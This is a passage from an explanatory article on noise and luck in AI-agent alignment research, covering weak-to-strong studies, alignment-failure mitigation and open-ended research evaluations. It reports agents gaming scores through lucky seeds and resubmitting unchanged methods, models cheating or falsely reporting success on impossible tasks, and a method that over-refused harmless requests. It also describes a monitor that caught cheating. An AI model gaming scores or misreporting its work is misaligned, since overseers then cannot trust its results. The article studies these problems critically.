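REUSE did much better than the Bonferroni correction, probably because it allows more error in the first rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 examples, the Bonferroni correction did almost as well, at 6.90 points.

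The guarantee applies to the system REUSE tests. If that system is a network that scored well because of a lucky seed, the network may really be better on new tasks, even though the recipe that produced it is no better than the old one. This distinction matters for any agent that can choose its own seeds, as some alignment agents have done.

The simplest rule accepted 75 false changes and still matched REUSE's final result. An agent that only has to deliver a good program could tolerate many false improvements, as long as the real ones outweigh them. But if the agent had to report which changes work, nearly one in five of its findings would be wrong.

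## What happens in automated alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Anthropic has begun to give parts of it to research agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs). In its two studies from 2026, the agents worked towards a numerical score, so seed noise and lucky runs caused much the same problems as in other automated research. Agents that work on open questions without a score tend instead to give up too early.

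### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a single problem, in which a larger language model has to learn from training data labeled by a small model that makes many mistakes. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main dataset, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

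The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% after learning from the teacher and 80% after learning from correct labels, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code through a forum, and could submit predictions on the test data as often as they liked.

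The 0.97 score is hard to interpret because submissions were unlimited, so it is the best of many noisy scores on the same test data. The results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which is about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

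### Sorting good labels from bad ones

The task itself requires separating structure from noise, because some of the teacher's labels are wrong and the wrong ones aren't marked for the student. Most of the methods Wen and colleagues describe deal with doubtful labels.

| Method | Treatment of doubtful labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe with evolutionary search | Gives less weight to labels that conflict with a pattern in the student's internal activity | 0.93 |
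| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects it | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own grouping of the data | 0.75 |
| Two-stage curriculum | Starts with the half that the teacher labelled most confidently, then adds the rest | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels on which the training loss falls least | 0.62 |

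The last method borrows the idea of epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The agent first had the student relabel the data, training it on one half to predict labels for the other. It then trained a trial model on the new labels and compared each example's loss the first and last times it appeared in training. The agent treated a large fall in loss as a sign of something learnable and a fall near zero as a sign of noise. It moved the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest falls towards 50/50, then trained the final model on all the examples.

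The filter treats examples that the trial model already predicts well as noise, because the loss on them hardly falls. It also measures the loss on the same example before and after the model trains on it, and a model can lower its loss on a wrong label by memorising it. Measuring progress this way also rewarded an agent for flipping a coin in the earlier example. The score of 0.62 is for the whole recipe, including the relabelling, so it doesn't show how much the filter helped. The agent used the filter only to sort training examples, not to choose which experiments to run.

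### Picking lucky seeds

One agent trained models with many random seeds, submitted them for scoring, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. With unlimited submissions, it didn't need to predict which seeds would be good, and its score could keep rising even if its training method never improved.

Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions stopped such tricks only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Agents in both Anthropic studies found other ways to raise their scores without solving the task, and the researchers disqualified the cases they detected.

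### Half a point on a production model

The team also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, a difference too small for the measurement to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the EM posterior method as the agents' most effective, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the highest.

Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude, and they didn't try richer ones. The result doesn't show that the method fails on large models, since a real gain of half a point would look the same. In the earlier example, where single runs scattered by 1 point, confirming a gain that small took 63 runs of each version. Running a production model that many times would be very expensive.

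### Do agents need different starting points?

In the main experiment, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents received no directions and soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team made less progress than the directed one, though Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human baseline.

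Crowding could lead a whole team to drop a learnable question. If one agent posts an unlucky early failure on the shared forum, the others may avoid that approach too.

However, the comparison used only one team per condition. A later Anthropic study of jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) ran seven teams of five agents in each of three conditions: five different human ideas, one shared human idea, or none. The teams with five ideas were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead. The two studies differ in several ways, and a vague direction may leave an agent more room than a complete proposal. Even so, the advantage of assigned directions in April could partly be luck.

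### Ten alignment failures

That later study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users against the evidence. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

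1. An agent reads earlier results, chooses a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
2. A monitor checks the code against the paper and the rules.
3. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and shares the scores with all five agents.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

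share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scores zero if it makes no progress on just one benchmark. This rewards broad improvements but makes the score very sensitive to luck on the weakest benchmark. Suppose a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. Its score is 14%. If luck raises the third figure to 4%, the score rises to 22%. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. For a model that starts at 50% on a benchmark of that size, the share closed has a standard error of about 7 points, so luck could easily produce a 3-point change.

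The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flawed measures of success. Chen and colleagues note that each figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. They therefore tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures.

They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept another test, Petri, for the end. Petri is an automated audit in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the responses. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the improvements were not just luck.

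In a smaller test, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is far more than the half-point gain in April, but it was the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit the agents were trying to score better on.

### Resubmitting a method for a better score

A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and the researchers excluded 39 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. One agent correctly recognised the noise, writing that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and decided to exploit it. Repeating a measurement is good practice if the agent averages the results, but these agents wanted to keep the highest score.

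Only one of the excluded attempts reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But excluding these attempts removes only a small part of the luck in the scores. No rule forbids an agent from submitting 20 slightly different methods of equal quality, and the best score will then be just as inflated as if it had submitted one method 20 times.

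Chen and colleagues also checked how much difference a higher rank made. For two of the failures, they ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different points in the ranking. Lower audit scores indicate safer behavior.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
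| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in the data that a model processes. Moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking brought nearly all of the improvement. The authors suggest that there may be a limit to what can be learned from the benchmarks, that small models may already be close to their safest behaviour, or that gains may continue too slowly to detect. Luck may also decide part of the order among the better methods, which would make the winner less exceptional than its rank implies.

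The study's comparisons of the agents' working conditions are even less certain. The sycophancy agents closed 23.3% of the gap with all their tools, and 29.4% without internet access but with a stored literature review. Losing internet access probably didn't help them, because each condition had only one run, and the study reports that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions.

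### Research without a score

Many research questions have no benchmark to improve on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a finished paper, and one or two of the paper's authors graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The paper was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings or remember them from its training.

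The two questions came from general AI research. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for their own use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The two agents handled the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, almost always based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage.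 Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents tested their boldest ideas first, so their weakest tests eliminated the most interesting possibilities. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could have tested these ideas properly. An AI reviewer of their drafts never recommended acceptance and objected that six hand-designed statistics could not rule out an advantage. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

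### How a weak test hides an answer

A null result is a failure to find an effect. It is underpowered if the test would probably have missed an effect of the size that matters. Suppose an agent is testing a training method that either raises the average score by 0.5 points or doesn't raise it, and considers the two equally likely before the test. Scores from single runs scatter by 1 point. The table shows how likely the agent should consider the gain if the result is not significant at the 5% level.

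| Runs of each version | Chance of detecting the gain | Probability that the gain is real after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 49% |
| 10 | 20% | 46% |
| 63 | 80% | 17% |

After ten runs of each version, a null result should barely change the agent's mind. Even if the two averages were exactly equal, the result would rule out only gains larger than about 0.9 points. An agent that records "no effect" and moves on has treated a learnable question as noise. If it tested six methods this way, and each had a true gain of 0.5 points, it would miss all six about a quarter of the time.

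An agent can avoid this mistake by reporting the range of effects that its test leaves open.

Human researchers face the same problem, as in the safeguards Chen and colleagues used. Their check on general ability rejected a trained model only if its 95% confidence interval on a benchmark fell entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, the check missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods reduced the ability to follow detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but every method passed. A standard test of the difference between two scores would have detected drops of about 8 to 9 points in the same data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged.

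### Two cases and newer models

Two papers are too few to show how often agents give up on answerable questions. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards presenting null results as findings. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

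They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent did better by using real data that had changed over time, but it again ran underpowered experiments and reported a negative finding. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best candidate at a larger scale. The failures don't seem specific to one model, although this was only one more run.

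The team plans further evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports more encouraging results with more recent models, but on an easier task. An agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about social problems, and a reviewer built on Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study before the agent revised its paper. All five runs produced a complete paper, and other AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop.

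The agent had instructions to run short feasibility tests and to discard or narrow questions it could not study well. This is a sensible way to avoid unanswerable questions, but it meant the agent never had to persist with a hard question someone else had chosen. No human experts graded the papers, so the study can't show whether newer models would have passed the shadow evaluations.

### Errors that human reviewers miss

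A reviewer can spot an underpowered test by counting the runs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about errors that reviewers would not notice. They argue that automated alignment research could make a dangerous AI system look safe even if none of the agents intended any harm:

1. Researchers can't safely test a very capable system by letting it loose and seeing whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.
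2. Deciding what this evidence means is a task without clear criteria, on which human judgement is often wrong in consistent ways.
3. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.
4. A final safety assessment combines many such results, and agents that share training data and assumptions may all be wrong together.
5. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but here the correction might come only after the system has caused serious harm.

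The fourth step matters because an agent can produce many papers very quickly. Ten papers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 provide only about as much evidence as two independent papers, by the formula used earlier for panels of language models. More runs would not remove an error that all the runs share.

Null results are especially risky in alignment research because much of the evidence that a system is safe comes from tests that found nothing wrong. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 300 conversations will miss it 97% of the time.

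Current models also handle impossible tasks badly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on programming tasks with no valid solution, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this will become harder as the research becomes more complex.

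### How much can benchmarks settle?

Chen and colleagues reply that researchers can already measure many alignment failures, so a benchmark chosen in advance can show whether a method works. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith makes the related point that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating.

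The ten failures in the August study support this reply up to a point. Its methods passed tests that the agents had never seen, and nobody had to judge whether the agents' arguments sounded convincing. But people still had to choose the benchmarks, and the results can depend heavily on that choice. When a team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, that method closed 2% of one gap and made the other 12% wider.

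Side effects are a similar problem. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method closed far more of the safety gap than the eventual winner, but partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers rejected it because they had expected this side effect and built a test for it, but a side effect nobody expected would have passed.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for failures that are too rare, too new or too dangerous to measure directly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off in which more direct feedback is less safe to obtain. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and propose work on predicting new failures and estimating the probability of rare ones.

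Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research projects whose results are too recent to be in their training data. Researchers could then check an agent's judgement against a known answer and count how often it abandons a question that the original team answered.
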